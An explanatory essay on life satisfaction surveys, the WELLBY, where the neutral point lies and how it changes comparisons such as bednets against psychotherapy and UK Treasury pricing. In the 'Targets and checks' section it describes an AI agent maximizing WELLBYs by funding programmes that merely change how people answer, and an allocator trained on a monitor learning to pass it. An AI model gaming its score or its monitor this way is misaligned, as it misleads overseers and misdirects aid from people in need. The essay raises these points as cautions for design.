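# Can life satisfaction surveys support the welfare comparisons an AI might optimize?

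## What the surveys ask, and what each kind of comparison requires

Life satisfaction surveys ask people to rate how their lives are going, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Marriage researchers, psychologists, gerontologists and others devised the questions between the 1920s and the 1970s, for purposes other than economics (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023, *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions*). The OECD (2025), the association of mostly wealthy countries that issues the main guidelines on the subject, reports that 89% of its members now collect life satisfaction in official statistics. Charities and policymakers increasingly use the answers to decide where money does the most good.

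An AI system that helped with such decisions would use these numbers too. It might also make comparisons that statistics offices rarely attempt, such as between people in very different countries, between treating depression and preventing deaths, or even between a larger population and a smaller one. An answer on a 0 to 10 scale may be good enough for some of these comparisons and useless for others.

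### The questions

Stone and Krueger, a psychologist and an economist who reviewed the field for the OECD, distinguish evaluative questions from experiential ones. Evaluative questions ask people to judge their lives. Experiential questions ask about affect, which is how good or bad a person feels during a moment or a day. Eudaimonic questions, a third group, ask about meaning and purpose.

The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) gives the standard evaluative question as "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). The OECD wants a considered judgement rather than a reading of the respondent's mood.

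The main alternative is the Cantril ladder. Respondents picture a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom is "the worst possible life for you". They then say which step they personally feel they stand on "at this time". The polling company Gallup has used the ladder worldwide since 2005, and the country rankings in the World Happiness Report are based on the answers.

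A typical affect question, from the UK's Office for National Statistics, is much narrower: "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" A person's yesterday may have been unusual, so the OECD advises against using its set of "yesterday" questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people.

The wording of a question affects the answers a good deal. *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* (Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2014 survey that randomly assigned about 3,000 American adults to one of eight wellbeing questions. The median answer was 8 for life satisfaction and 6 for the ladder. Because assignment was random, the two-point gap very likely comes from the questions rather than from one group having better lives.

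Part of the explanation may be that a ladder makes people think of power and money. In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) asked 1,581 UK adults to answer different versions of the question and then describe the top of the scale in their own words. For the original ladder, 17.3% of the words concerned power or money, and the share fell by more than a third when the researchers removed the ladder image. The same respondents said which step they would like to be on. The average was 8.4, and fewer than a third chose the top. This would be surprising if 10 meant the best possible life for the person answering, and it is a problem for any system that treats 10 as everyone's goal.

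There is a reasonable case for preferring the life satisfaction question to the ladder. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) reports data on about 197,000 people. In all 22 countries and territories, life satisfaction correlated more strongly than the ladder with eleven other wellbeing questions. The average correlation with happiness, for instance, was 0.71 for life satisfaction and 0.59 for the ladder. Some of the difference may be an artefact, because the life satisfaction question was in the same block of questions as the other eleven.

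### What respondents have in mind

A score is easier to use if it is clear whose life it describes and over what period. In a second survey, in 2022, Benjamin and colleagues trained 1,497 American adults to divide 100 points among time periods, and again among circles of people, according to how they had understood each question. For "happy yesterday", respondents gave 88 points to the past week. For the other four questions, including life satisfaction, they gave only 47 to 58 points to the past week, 15 to 17 to the rest of the past month, 10 to 14 to the rest of the past year, 6 to 9 to the more distant past, and 11 to 14 to the future. When they divided the points for life satisfaction among people, they gave 72 to themselves and most of the rest to family.

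This is a problem for adding up scores. Adding one year's score to the next assumes that each describes its own year, but about a fifth of the weight in people's answers falls outside the past year. That imprecision is probably tolerable. The weight people give to family is a bigger problem, since a policy that helps one child may also raise the parents' answers, partly because the parents are better off and partly because they are reporting on the child. A simple total then counts some of the child's gain more than once.

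People also differ in how they read the questions. Respondents aged 18 to 35 gave the past week about 10 points more weight than those over 55 did, so a comparison of young and old partly compares recent mood with a longer period of life. These findings rely on people's ability to report how they reached an answer, which they do quickly. The median time in the 2014 survey was 12.6 seconds.

Answers to life satisfaction questions carry real information. Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, put the same questions twice to 3,938 American adults, 27 days apart on average. The correlation between first and second answers was 0.74 for life satisfaction and 0.71 for the ladder, but 0.57 for happiness yesterday and 0.45 for anxiety yesterday. Some of the instability in those last two must reflect real change from day to day. If an answer is a true value plus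 random error, 0.74 implies that about a quarter of the variation between people is noise, which largely disappears in the average of a big sample. The answers also relate to people's choices. Benjamin and colleagues cite earlier work on medical students choosing hospital placements. The trade-offs implied by the students' predicted wellbeing (between prestige and social life, say) correlated at 0.69 to 0.85 with the trade-offs implied by their actual rankings. The weights that the 2014 respondents gave to twelve areas of life likewise correlated at 0.77 with the importance of those areas in other people's hypothetical choices. The OECD also points to studies in which dissatisfaction predicted behaviour, with unhappy workers quitting more often and unhappy spouses divorcing more often. But none of this evidence settles whether two people use the scale in the same way, because someone who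 always answers two points too low will look perfectly reliable.

### From an answer to a quantity

Let *w* be how well a person's life is actually going and *r* the number the person reports. Scale use is the rule that turns *w* into *r*.

Measurement is ordinal if a higher *r* means a higher *w* but the size of the gap means nothing. The scores 4, 5 and 8 then give the same information as 4, 7 and 7.5. Measurement is cardinal if the size of the gaps is also informative. The usual cardinal assumption is linearity, *r* = *a* + *bw*, which means that every step on the scale represents an equal change in wellbeing. Going from 4 to 5 is then as large an improvement as going from 8 to 9.

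Comparability means that the same score represents the same level of wellbeing, whoever gives it. Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, illustrate how this can fail with two imaginary respondents, Peter and Anna. Peter reports a higher score than Anna for the same level of wellbeing. Such differences average out in large samples if they are random, but not if one country or age group answers like Peter and another like Anna.

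If Peter and Anna differ only in their starting points (the *a* in the formula), their levels are not comparable but their gains are, because subtracting one of a person's scores from another cancels the constant. If the size of their steps (the *b*) differs, their gains are not comparable either. These comparisons also assume that wellbeing itself, and not only the reports of it, can be compared between people at all. The 2023 review by Benjamin and colleagues lists this philosophical assumption separately.

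The neutral point is the score at which a life, or a period of life, is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Samuelsson and colleagues use the term for the level at which existing and not existing are equally good for someone, and they distinguish it from the level at which a person is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. These two levels may or may not coincide, and neither has to be at 0 on the questionnaire.

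If linearity and comparability both hold, analysts can count in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point on a 0 to 10 wellbeing scale, for one person, for one year. A programme that raises 100 people from 6 to 8 for a year produces 2 × 100 × 1 = 200 WELLBYs. Analysts don't need to know the neutral point for this calculation, because the same people are alive with or without the programme.

### Five comparisons

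The comparisons that someone might want to make with these scores differ greatly in what they require. In rising order of demand:

1. Did a group's wellbeing rise? The scale has to mean the same thing to people before and after, without scale norming, which is a drift in what its points mean to the same person. The same sort of people also have to answer both times, which is hard to guarantee when response rates are low (17% for the UK's official wellbeing survey in early 2023). If every member of the group moves up or stays put, ordinal answers are enough. If some rise and others fall, setting the gains against the losses already takes rough linearity and comparability.

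2. Which of two policies helps more? A point gained under one policy has to be worth about as much as a point gained under the other. That means steps of similar size across people, and approximate linearity wherever the two policies act on different parts of the scale. Constant differences between people cancel out. A randomized trial within one population helps further, since differences in scale use tend to balance between its arms. The policies must also leave scale use alone: a course that taught people to rate the same life more generously would raise *r* and not *w*.

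3. How many times more does it help? Suppose one policy moves people from 2 to 4 and another moves the same number from 7 to 8. Taken at face value the first does twice as much good. If a step near the top is really worth one and a half steps near the bottom, the first policy still wins, but only by a factor of 1.33. The ranking survives this kind of distortion up to a factor of two, while the ratio changes with any distortion at all. Budget decisions usually need the ratio, because a policy that costs three times as much has to do more than three times the good.

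4. Is it better to extend one person's life or to improve the lives of others? This needs everything above and a neutral point as well, because the alternative to the extra year is no year. It also needs comparability of levels, since a constant difference between two people's answers no longer cancels. The stakes are large: Samuelsson and colleagues show that an extra year for 100 people at 6 yields 600 WELLBYs with the neutral point at 0 and only 100 with it at 5, against 200 for the programme in the example above.

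5. Is it good to add a life? Here the score has to cover a whole life, though respondents mostly have recent weeks and months in mind. The neutral point has to be the one for starting a life, which may differ from the one for continuing a life already under way. And the comparison needs an ethical premise about whether bringing a happy person into existence counts as a benefit in the first place. Philosophers disagree about that, and no survey of living people can supply the answer.

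### Targets and checks

The harm from an error in any of these assumptions depends on how the score is used. It can be a target, which a system is trained or told to maximize, or a check, which someone consults to test or veto decisions made on other grounds.

Suppose a health service gives an AI agent its annual budget and tells it to buy as many WELLBYs as possible. The agent has to weigh talking therapies against hip replacements, cancer drugs and neonatal care, so it needs ratios of benefit and a neutral point. If the budget includes fertility treatment, it also needs a view on adding lives. Someone has to set the neutral point, and changing it from 0 to 5 would move money from life-saving drugs to therapy with no change in any patient. The agent will also look for the cheapest way to raise the score, which may be to fund programmes that mostly change how people answer, or to treat patients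 from groups whose scores are easy to raise. Random errors in the scale tend to average out in an ordinary survey, but an agent that searches for high scores will seek out cases where the errors push scores up.

Suppose that the health service sets its budget by clinical need, cost and law, and that a second AI system only monitors the result. It tracks life satisfaction in each district and raises an alarm if, after a clinic closes, more people there score 4 or below, the OECD's threshold for low life satisfaction. This requires little more than the first comparison, whether a group's wellbeing rose or fell. A false alarm would take up an afternoon of an official's time.

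Such a monitor can miss deaths. If the closure kills some of the sickest patients, they drop out of the next survey, and the district's average may go up. A life satisfaction check therefore needs to be used alongside death rates. It also works as a check only while the allocation isn't chosen to pass it. If engineers train an allocating agent on the monitor's results, the agent learns to produce budgets that the monitor doesn't flag, which makes the score an optimization target again.

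## What zero on the scale could mean, and how much depends on it

On most life satisfaction questions, 0 means "not at all satisfied". That label doesn't establish whether a life at 0, or at 3, is bad for the person living it. Anyone who wants to weigh longer lives against better ones has to decide which score is neutral, and researchers have put it anywhere from 0 to the middle of the scale. They disagree partly because "neutral" has several meanings.

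### Three senses of "neutral"

A period of someone's life can be neutral because they feel neither good nor bad or, on a satisfaction scale, because they are neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. A life can also be neutral because continuing it would be neither better nor worse for the person than dying, or because coming into existence was neither good nor bad for them.

Suppose Ruth, a 50-year-old teacher, says her good and bad feelings would cancel out at 5. She would still want to go on living at any score above 2, because she has two teenagers, a half-written book and a fear of dying. But she says a life would have to reach 4 to be worth bringing someone into the world only for that person's own sake. She sets this threshold higher than 2 because someone who doesn't exist yet has none of those reasons to go on living.

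Ruth's three answers are consistent because each rests on a different comparison. She gets 5 by comparing good feelings with bad ones, 2 by comparing more life with death, and 4 by comparing a whole life with no life at all. Other people may put the three numbers in a different order. David Benatar, a philosopher who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, argues that a life must meet a higher standard to be worth starting than to be worth continuing, and his view implies that Ruth's 4 is much too low.

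Philosophers and economists have often tried to get one of these numbers from another. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick put zero wellbeing at the point where a person is indifferent between suicide and carrying on. The economist Partha Dasgupta objects that people in deep misery may cling to life because of religion, fear of the process of dying, loyalty to their families, or an evolved resistance to suicide. If so, someone who is indifferent is probably well below zero. Dasgupta would ask instead which lives we would be willing to create. The philosopher Christopher Cowie points out that this test is circular, because the obvious way to decide whether to create someone for their own sake is to ask whether their life would be good for them.

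### How the neutral point enters the sum

The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that evaluates charities by their effect on wellbeing, uses a formula for the value of extending a life. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, give it as:

wellbeing gained = Σ (*W*ₜ − *N*) × (1 − *δ*)ᵗ + *G* × *NR*

*W*ₜ is the person's reported wellbeing in year *t*, and *N* is the neutral point. The sum runs over all the years gained. The discount rate *δ* gives later years less weight to allow for uncertainty about the future. *G* is the grief avoided by each person who would have been bereaved, and *NR* is the number of those people.

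Suppose a treatment gives someone 30 more years of life at 7 out of 10. Ignoring discounting and grief, it is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5, and (7 − 2) × 30 = 150 if the neutral point is 2. Lowering the neutral point from 5 to 2 therefore makes the same treatment 2.5 times as valuable.

Raising *N* by one point removes one WELLBY for each year gained, whoever the patient is, so the proportional effect is much larger for people close to the neutral point. If the patient's score is 5.5 rather than 7, the 30 years are worth either 15 or 105 WELLBYs, a sevenfold difference. If it is 4, they are worth either −30 or 60, so with the higher neutral point, saving this person counts as a harm. Discounting doesn't change these ratios as long as the person's score stays constant, because it shrinks both totals by the same proportion.

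A neutral point is also specific to the survey question. In the 2014 experiment, the median answer was 8 on the life satisfaction question and 6 on the Cantril ladder. If analysts set neutral at 5 on both, an extra year of life at the median is worth 3 WELLBYs on the life satisfaction question and 1 on the ladder.

### Zero, five or something between

The main reasons to put the neutral point at 0 are that it is simple and never counts anyone's survival as a loss. Plant, McGuire and Dupret (2022), in *The Elephant in the Bednet*, report that some wellbeing researchers lean towards this view but can't find much justification for it. If 0 is neutral, no life can count as bad, even one of constant agony, because the scale doesn't go below 0.

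Health economists have faced the same choice. They often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. QALYs can be negative for states worse than death, but a similar measure, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), doesn't allow negative values. Plant and colleagues argue that ruling out negative values biases health spending towards extending lives. It also makes the case for assisted dying unintelligible, because that case depends on death sometimes being better for a person than staying alive.

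Negative values also make people uneasy, with some reason. In a study of elderly Swedes by Bernfort and colleagues (2018), 1.8% had health conditions with negative QALY weights, and 45% of that group said they were happy or fairly happy. This is good evidence that the QALY puts zero in the wrong place for many people. But the other 55% said they were not happy, so the result isn't evidence that there is no zero point.

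The case for 5 is more principled. If wellbeing is life satisfaction, someone who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied presumably has zero wellbeing, and the middle of the scale naturally represents that state. But many people score below 5. Average life satisfaction in Rwanda is around 3, so if the neutral point is 5, the formula counts an extra year of life for the average Rwandan as a loss of two WELLBYs.

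Most people will find that conclusion very hard to believe. One could avoid it by lowering the neutral point, or by deciding that life satisfaction is the wrong measure because Rwandans may be happy without being satisfied. One could also keep the neutral point at 5 and expect Rwandan scores to rise enough for a life saved now to be good overall. But the value of a child's survival would then depend on a forecast of economic growth, which seems like a bad result.

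A neutral point between 0 and 5 avoids both extremes, and the survey estimates mostly fall there, although they range from 0.56 to 6.05. Dupret and Plant think that any choice in this range is arguably ad hoc, because no theory explains why it should be 2 rather than 3. A neutral point below 5 also makes the scale lopsided. If it is 2, the best possible year is worth +8 and the worst is worth −2, so one year of complete satisfaction makes up for four years at the very bottom. Many people believe roughly the opposite, that the worst lives are worse than the best lives are good. Someone who believes this and still wants a neutral point of 2 has to accept that the scale isn't linear near the bottom.

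### How theories of wellbeing fix zero

Hedonism is the view that wellbeing consists in happiness, meaning the balance of pleasant over unpleasant feeling, so zero is where the two cancel out. If 5 on a happiness scale means neither happy nor unhappy, a hedonist should put the neutral point at 5 on that scale. To place it on a life satisfaction scale, the hedonist has to find out which satisfaction score goes with an even balance of feeling. That score may be well below 5 if people who have fairly pleasant days are often dissatisfied with their lives.

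Dupret and Plant suggest this could be why people tend to put neutral at around 2 for life satisfaction. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by prompting people at random moments to record how they feel, then looking at the life satisfaction scores of those whose good and bad feelings roughly balance.

Hedonism also brings Ruth's three numbers closer together. For a hedonist, a life is worth continuing for the person's own sake if the feelings still to come are good on balance, and worth starting if the feelings over the whole life are good on balance. If Ruth says 2 because her teenagers need her, the hedonist will reply that this is a good reason to stay alive but is not about her own wellbeing.

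Someone who thinks that wellbeing is life satisfaction has more freedom in choosing where to put zero, and can put it at 5, as above. But if people's own judgements determine how well their lives are going, perhaps they also determine the score at which life stops being worth continuing. The neutral point would then vary from person to person. Suppose two people both answer 3, but the first puts neutral at 1 and the second puts it at 4. Another year is worth +2 to the first and −1 to the second, so no single value of *N* is right for both.

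Differences between people's neutral points matter less for large budgets than they might seem to. The formula subtracts *N* once for each person in each year, so an average neutral point gives the right total as long as the people whose lives a policy extends have the same average as the people surveyed. That condition could easily fail, because patients with a serious illness may have moved their neutral point a long way from where healthy respondents put it.

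The philosopher Daniel Haybron has a more basic worry about using life satisfaction to measure wellbeing. Being satisfied with your life is partly an attitude you choose, and your reasons for choosing it may have little to do with how well things are going for you. A woman who is poor and chronically ill may feel that it would be ungrateful to be dissatisfied when she has a loving family. Someone else with the same life may feel that contentment shows a lack of ambition. The two could agree on how well such a life goes for the person living it, and the first could still answer 8 and the second 4.

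This seems to matter little when the surveys are used to judge policies that improve lives. If gratitude adds two points to the woman's answer both before and after a treatment, it cancels out of the measured gain. In a big sample, grateful and ambitious people may also roughly balance. But when a policy extends lives, the woman's whole score for each added year goes into the sum, so two points of gratitude over 30 years add 60 WELLBYs.

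A defender of the life satisfaction view can also say that gratitude isn't a distortion, since people's own standards determine whether their lives go well or badly. This is consistent, but it implies that a sermon on gratitude that moves a congregation from 5 to 7 does each member as much good as curing an illness that had lowered their score by two points.

On desire-based views, wellbeing means getting what you want. Zero might be the point where satisfied and frustrated desires balance, weighted by their strength. If what matters is what people want for their lives as a whole, zero is instead the point where someone is indifferent between having their life and not having it. This probably puts the neutral point low, since most people strongly want to go on living, including many who feel bad most of the time.

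On some views, wellbeing is just the absence of frustrated preferences and other troubles. The online essay *Critique of MacAskill's "Is it good to make happy people?"* describes these views in reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, who defends the value of creating happy lives. They imply that a completely untroubled life is as good as a life can be and is worth zero in itself. It can still be valuable for what it does for others. The neutral point on a satisfaction scale would then be at or near 10, so extra years would almost never add anything for the person who lives them.

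So far we have assumed that the value of a life depends entirely on what it contains. Some philosophers think that being alive is also good in itself, which would lower the neutral point, because a year with slightly more bad than good in it could still be worth having. Lee argues against every version of this idea in *The Neutrality of Life*. If being alive adds a fixed amount of value each year, a long enough life without any pleasure, knowledge or satisfied desire is better than a good human life. If most of the value comes at the start, a very short life of nothing but suffering is worth living. Lee finds both results implausible and concludes that life itself is neutral.

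Population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist, can add another number, the critical level. On a critical-level view, adding a life makes the world better only if the life is better than this level, which is set above neutral. If the neutral point is 2 and the critical level is 4, a 70-year life at 3 is worth 70 WELLBYs to the person who lives it but counts as −70 in the total. The view is attractive because it avoids what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that some huge population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. Its drawback is that creating people who are glad to be alive can count as a harm, and even as a bigger harm than creating a smaller number of people whose lives are miserable. The critical level applies to creating lives, not to extending them. It is a moral judgement, so life satisfaction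 surveys can't determine it.

### The Treasury's neutral point

The UK government has had to pick a number. Its Green Book, the manual officials follow when they appraise public spending, tells them to put benefits into pounds where they can. The current edition, *The Green Book (2026)*, keeps the WELLBY and refers officials to separate guidance for its price. That guidance, the government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, dates from July 2021. In June 2026, an MP asked whether the Treasury planned to update it. According to *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, cited the 2021 version and didn't announce a revision.

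The guidance gets its lower price for a WELLBY from the price of a QALY, which is £70,158 in 2019 money. People without health problems report life satisfaction of about 8, so the guidance sets full health at 8. It sets death at 1. A year in full health is then worth 8 − 1 = 7 WELLBYs, and one WELLBY is worth £70,158 / 7 = £10,023.

The same calculation values a point of satisfaction at £8,770 if the neutral point is 0, £11,693 if it is 2, and £23,386 if it is 5. A higher neutral point divides the fixed price of a QALY among fewer points of satisfaction, so each point is valued more highly, and policies that improve lives look better relative to policies that save them.

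This calculation gives the guidance's lower price. The upper price, about £16,000, comes from an estimate of what people would pay for greater life satisfaction, and the recommended price of £13,000 is halfway between the two. Moving the neutral point from 1 to 2 would therefore raise the recommended price only to about £14,000, with the same rounding.

The reasons for choosing 1 are fairly weak. The guidance cites a small unpublished survey by Peasgood and colleagues in which people became indifferent between living and dying at about 2. It then uses a lower value because only about 0.01% of people take their own lives, while a much larger share report satisfaction of 2 or below. But 0.01% is roughly the suicide rate for a single year, while the larger share counts everyone who is that dissatisfied at a given time. Dasgupta's objection also applies, since people may be afraid of dying or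 unwilling to hurt their families, however bad their lives are.

Other evidence in the guidance suggests a value higher than 1. People in "very bad" health report average satisfaction of around 5, and even very bad health is supposed to be better than a QALY value of 0. The UK government's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021), which explains the reasoning behind the guidance, acknowledges that the choice of 1 is uncertain and calls for more research.

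The guidance also fits poorly with its own neutral point. An official who prices a year of full health at £70,158 and a WELLBY at the recommended £13,000 values that year at 5.4 WELLBYs rather than 7. If full health is an 8, the implied neutral point is 2.6. At the upper price of £16,000 per WELLBY, it is 3.6. Probably few officials who use these prices together have noticed that doing so changes the value they assign to staying alive.

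The Green Book limits the damage by requiring officials to weigh risks, effects they can't price and the distribution of the gains as well as the totals. Officials are also supposed to calculate "switching values", which are how far an assumption would have to change before an option stopped being good value for money. A spending system that only maximized WELLBYs per pound would have none of these safeguards unless someone built them in.

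### Bednets against psychotherapy

Plant and colleagues compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bednets, with StrongMinds, which provides group therapy for depression in Africa. The ranking of the two charities switched at a neutral point of about 0.75. Plant and colleagues assumed that the average person who dies of malaria is 20 and would otherwise have lived to 70, with life satisfaction of 4.95. They put the cost of preventing one death at $3,000.

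With a neutral point of 0, preventing a death is worth 4.95 × 50, or about 247 WELLBYs, which comes to 83 per $1,000. Less grief and higher incomes add about 7 more. Therapy produced 77 WELLBYs per $1,000 wherever the neutral point was, because it improves lives without extending them. The same inputs give these results for other neutral points:

| Neutral point | Bednets (WELLBYs per $1,000) | Therapy (WELLBYs per $1,000) |
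|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 77 |
| 1 | 73 | 77 |
| 2 | 56 | 77 |
| 5 | 6 | 77 |

If the zero point is 5, all of the nets' remaining value comes from less grief and higher incomes. Saving lives counts as slightly negative, because the life satisfaction of the people saved is 4.95, just under 5.

The comparison also depends on a philosophical choice about how bad death is. The figures above assume deprivationism, the view that death is bad for people to the extent that it deprives them of future wellbeing. On the time-relative interest account, a death also matters less if the person has only a weak psychological connection to their future self, as a baby does. This makes a big difference to the value of nets, since 58% of the people who die of malaria are under five. In one illustration, saving a five-year-old who would live another 65 years is worth 65 good years if full connection comes at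 age 5, but only 12 if it comes at 25. Therapy beat nets by 1.1 to 12.5 times on every version of this account that Plant and colleagues tried. On the Epicurean view, death isn't bad for the person who dies at all, so the neutral point no longer affects the comparison.

Someone who is unsure about the neutral point can average over the possibilities. The formula is linear in *N*, so giving equal odds to 0 and 5 produces the same expected total as being certain of 2.5. But an AI agent that maximized the expected total would still put its whole budget into one charity, and would move all of it if new evidence took its estimate past the switching value. Plant and colleagues also describe dividing the money according to one's confidence in each view. A donor who is sure that the neutral point is below 1, and 30% confident in deprivationism, would give 30% to nets and the rest to therapy. This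 split is less efficient under any single view, but small revisions to the evidence then lead to small changes in spending.

GiveWell, the charity evaluator that has long recommended bednets, disputed the estimate for therapy in 2023. The Unjournal's *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (2026), a briefing for a research workshop, lists four of its concerns:

- Many of the trials measured depression and not life satisfaction, so the Happier Lives Institute had to convert one into the other.
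- The total depends heavily on how long the benefits last, and the institute had to assume this.
- People who have just had therapy may report feeling better partly because they think the researchers want to hear it.
- Journals are more likely to publish trials that found large effects.

These are mostly reasons to think that 77 was too high, and they would apply wherever the neutral point was. By November 2024 the institute had cut its own figure for StrongMinds to about 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, according to The Unjournal.

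This changes how much the neutral point matters. If therapy produces 40 WELLBYs per $1,000 and the old figures for nets still hold, the switching value rises from 0.75 to about 3. Nets then do more good than therapy at most of the neutral points that people have seriously proposed. But the old figures for nets may well be too favorable. Plant and colleagues also quote $4,500 as the cost of saving a child's life, and if preventing a death costs that much, the switching value is about 1.9. That is very close to the neutral point of 2 in the survey that the Treasury cites, so either intervention could rank higher.

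GiveWell uses "moral weights" rather than WELLBYs for its own comparisons. It derives the weights from surveys of its staff, its donors and the people its charities serve. In the 2020 version, saving the life of a child aged five to nine was worth as much as doubling someone's consumption for 134 years. Plant and colleagues complain that GiveWell doesn't publish reasons for accepting one weight rather than another.

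Funders who don't use WELLBYs still face the underlying choice. When a reader objected that researchers shouldn't be deciding who lives and who dies, Samuelsson and colleagues replied that health systems and donors already make such decisions whenever they divide a limited budget. The figure of 134 years also depends on how good the child's remaining years are likely to be compared with not having them. The people who answered GiveWell's surveys must have made some assumption about this, but we can't tell from the weight what it was.

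## Surveys that ask people to place the neutral point

Researchers have also asked people directly where the neutral point is. Dupret and Plant list eight estimates from five projects. IDinsight, a research organisation that works with GiveWell, surveyed people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. Peasgood and colleagues ran the small UK survey that the Treasury cites, and the Happier Lives Institute ran its own UK pilot. Moss, at the think tank Rethink Priorities, surveyed two small groups. Jamison and colleagues surveyed 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK, but had not published the results as of September 2026. The Peasgood and Moss surveys are also unpublished.

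| Study | What respondents had to judge | Sample | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDinsight | The step of the ladder that is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| Happier Lives Institute | The life satisfaction at which their life would stop being worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| Peasgood and colleagues | How much length of life to give up for a better life | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| Jamison and colleagues | Policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
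| Rethink Priorities | The level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Jamison and colleagues | Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, as above | 2.54 |
| Happier Lives Institute | The point where they would be as satisfied as dissatisfied | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| Rethink Priorities | The lowest acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

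Rethink Priorities and Jamison and colleagues used scales from 0 to 100, so Dupret and Plant divided those answers by ten.

### The same people, four points apart

The Happier Lives Institute pilot is the most informative of the small studies, because the same people answered two different questions about neutrality. Samuelsson and colleagues recruited 128 UK adults online and asked them all where they would put themselves if they were exactly as satisfied as dissatisfied. The average was 5.30, and 69.5% chose 5. They also asked 79 of them at what level of life satisfaction their life would "cease being worth living", ignoring any effects on other people. The average was 1.26, with 48.1% choosing 0 and 21.5% choosing 1.

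Neither differences between samples nor chance can explain a four-point gap within one group of people. The answers to the second question had a standard deviation of 2.08, so with 79 respondents the margin of error on the average is about half a point in each direction. A bigger survey probably wouldn't bring 1.26 and 5.30 much closer together. Most of these respondents seem to think that a person can be quite dissatisfied with their life even though it is worth living.

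Dupret and Plant guess that someone at about 2 for life satisfaction may still feel as much good as bad. If that were the whole explanation, people should put neutral near the middle of a scale that measures feelings directly. The Rethink Priorities survey used a scale close to that, running from the worst pain, suffering and unhappiness to the best pleasure, positive experience and happiness. Respondents still said they would rather be alive than dead at anything above 24.9 out of 100. Jamison and colleagues got similar numbers from a far larger sample, also with a scale that mixed several kinds of wellbeing.

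If we take their answers literally, these respondents would choose to go on living with much more suffering than pleasure. If the worst suffering is further from neutral than the best pleasure is, the point where pleasure and suffering balance lies above 50, which makes the answers even harder to explain. Fear of death, or a sense that being alive is worth something in itself, would explain them better than Dupret and Plant's guess does. But 35 people is a very small sample, and because the scale combines pain with unhappiness, respondents had to decide for themselves what 25 would be like.

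The 6.05 from Rethink Priorities probably isn't a neutral point. Respondents gave the lowest level they would find acceptable for an extra year of life, and "acceptable" is a higher standard than "better than nothing". Many people would call a salary of £15,000 unacceptable and still prefer it to no salary.

Jamison and colleagues are the only researchers in the table who asked about both death and non-existence. Their respondents, like Benatar, set a higher threshold for starting a life than for continuing one, but only by 0.15 of a point. Perhaps most people see little difference between the two, or perhaps the respondents didn't notice the difference, since a policy that "saves" someone from never existing is strange to imagine and easy to confuse with saving a life.

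Some evidence suggests that people consider life satisfaction when they weigh a longer life against a better one. In *Sick but satisfied*, Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya (2013) had people choose between dying sooner in full health and living longer with an illness. Respondents were more likely to prefer the shorter, healthy life when the description of the illness included low satisfaction, and less likely when it included high satisfaction. So a low score makes extra years less attractive, but people say those years are worth nothing only when the score is very low.

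### What the average of 2.82 averages

The mean of the eight estimates is 2.82, and Dupret and Plant suggest that people cite the newer figures, or their summary, in place of the Peasgood result. The individual figures are useful, but the mean is not a good estimate of anything. Answers to the six questions about death, non-existence or a life worth living average 1.87, and the highest is 2.54. The other two answers are 5.30 and 6.05. The mean is therefore higher than all six answers that matter for extending lives, and much lower than the other two.

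Dupret and Plant also give an average weighted by sample size, which is 2.58. This counts Jamison and colleagues' 1,800 respondents twice, once for each question, so they supply 3,600 of the 4,088 answers, or 88% of the weight. Different choices about what to include give quite different results:

| Estimates included | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| All eight | 2.58 |
| All eight, counting Jamison's respondents once | 2.67 |
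| The six about death, non-existence or a life worth living, counting Jamison's respondents once | 2.34 |
| The same six without Jamison | 1.45 |

Anyone who needs a single neutral point for life-saving programmes could defend about 2, with 0.5 to 2.5 as the range to test. Within that range, the value of an extra year of life for very poor people still varies widely. IDinsight's respondents averaged 2.8 on the Cantril ladder, according to a reader's summary under GiveWell's *New research on moral weights* (2019). If the neutral point is 0.56, an extra year at 2.8 is worth 2.24 WELLBYs. If it is 2.54, the year is worth 0.26, less than an eighth as much.

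The range also affects the comparison between bednets and therapy. With the reduced estimate for therapy, the switching value was about 3, or about 1.9 if preventing a death costs more. All six estimates are below 3, so nets do better if that is the switching value. If it is 1.9, nets do better under IDinsight's estimate of 0.56 and the pilot's 1.26, while therapy does better under the other four.

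A grant officer who uses WELLBYs as a check can set the neutral point at 0.5 and then at 2.5 to see whether the ranking changes, which is roughly what Dupret and Plant recommend.

### People who have no neutral point

Averaging neutral points assumes that every respondent has one. About a third of IDinsight's respondents said that no life could be worse than death, often because they thought life has a value nobody can measure. The average of 0.56 excludes them. Counting them as 0 would lower it to about 0.37, but that isn't quite right either, because they would accept a life at 0. Their neutral point, if they have one, is somewhere below the bottom of the scale.

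The pilot has a milder version of this problem. Someone who answers 0 may mean that a life at the bottom of the scale wouldn't be worth living, or may have picked the lowest number available because no score seemed bad enough. If many of the 48.1% chose 0 for the second reason, the true average is lower than 1.26.

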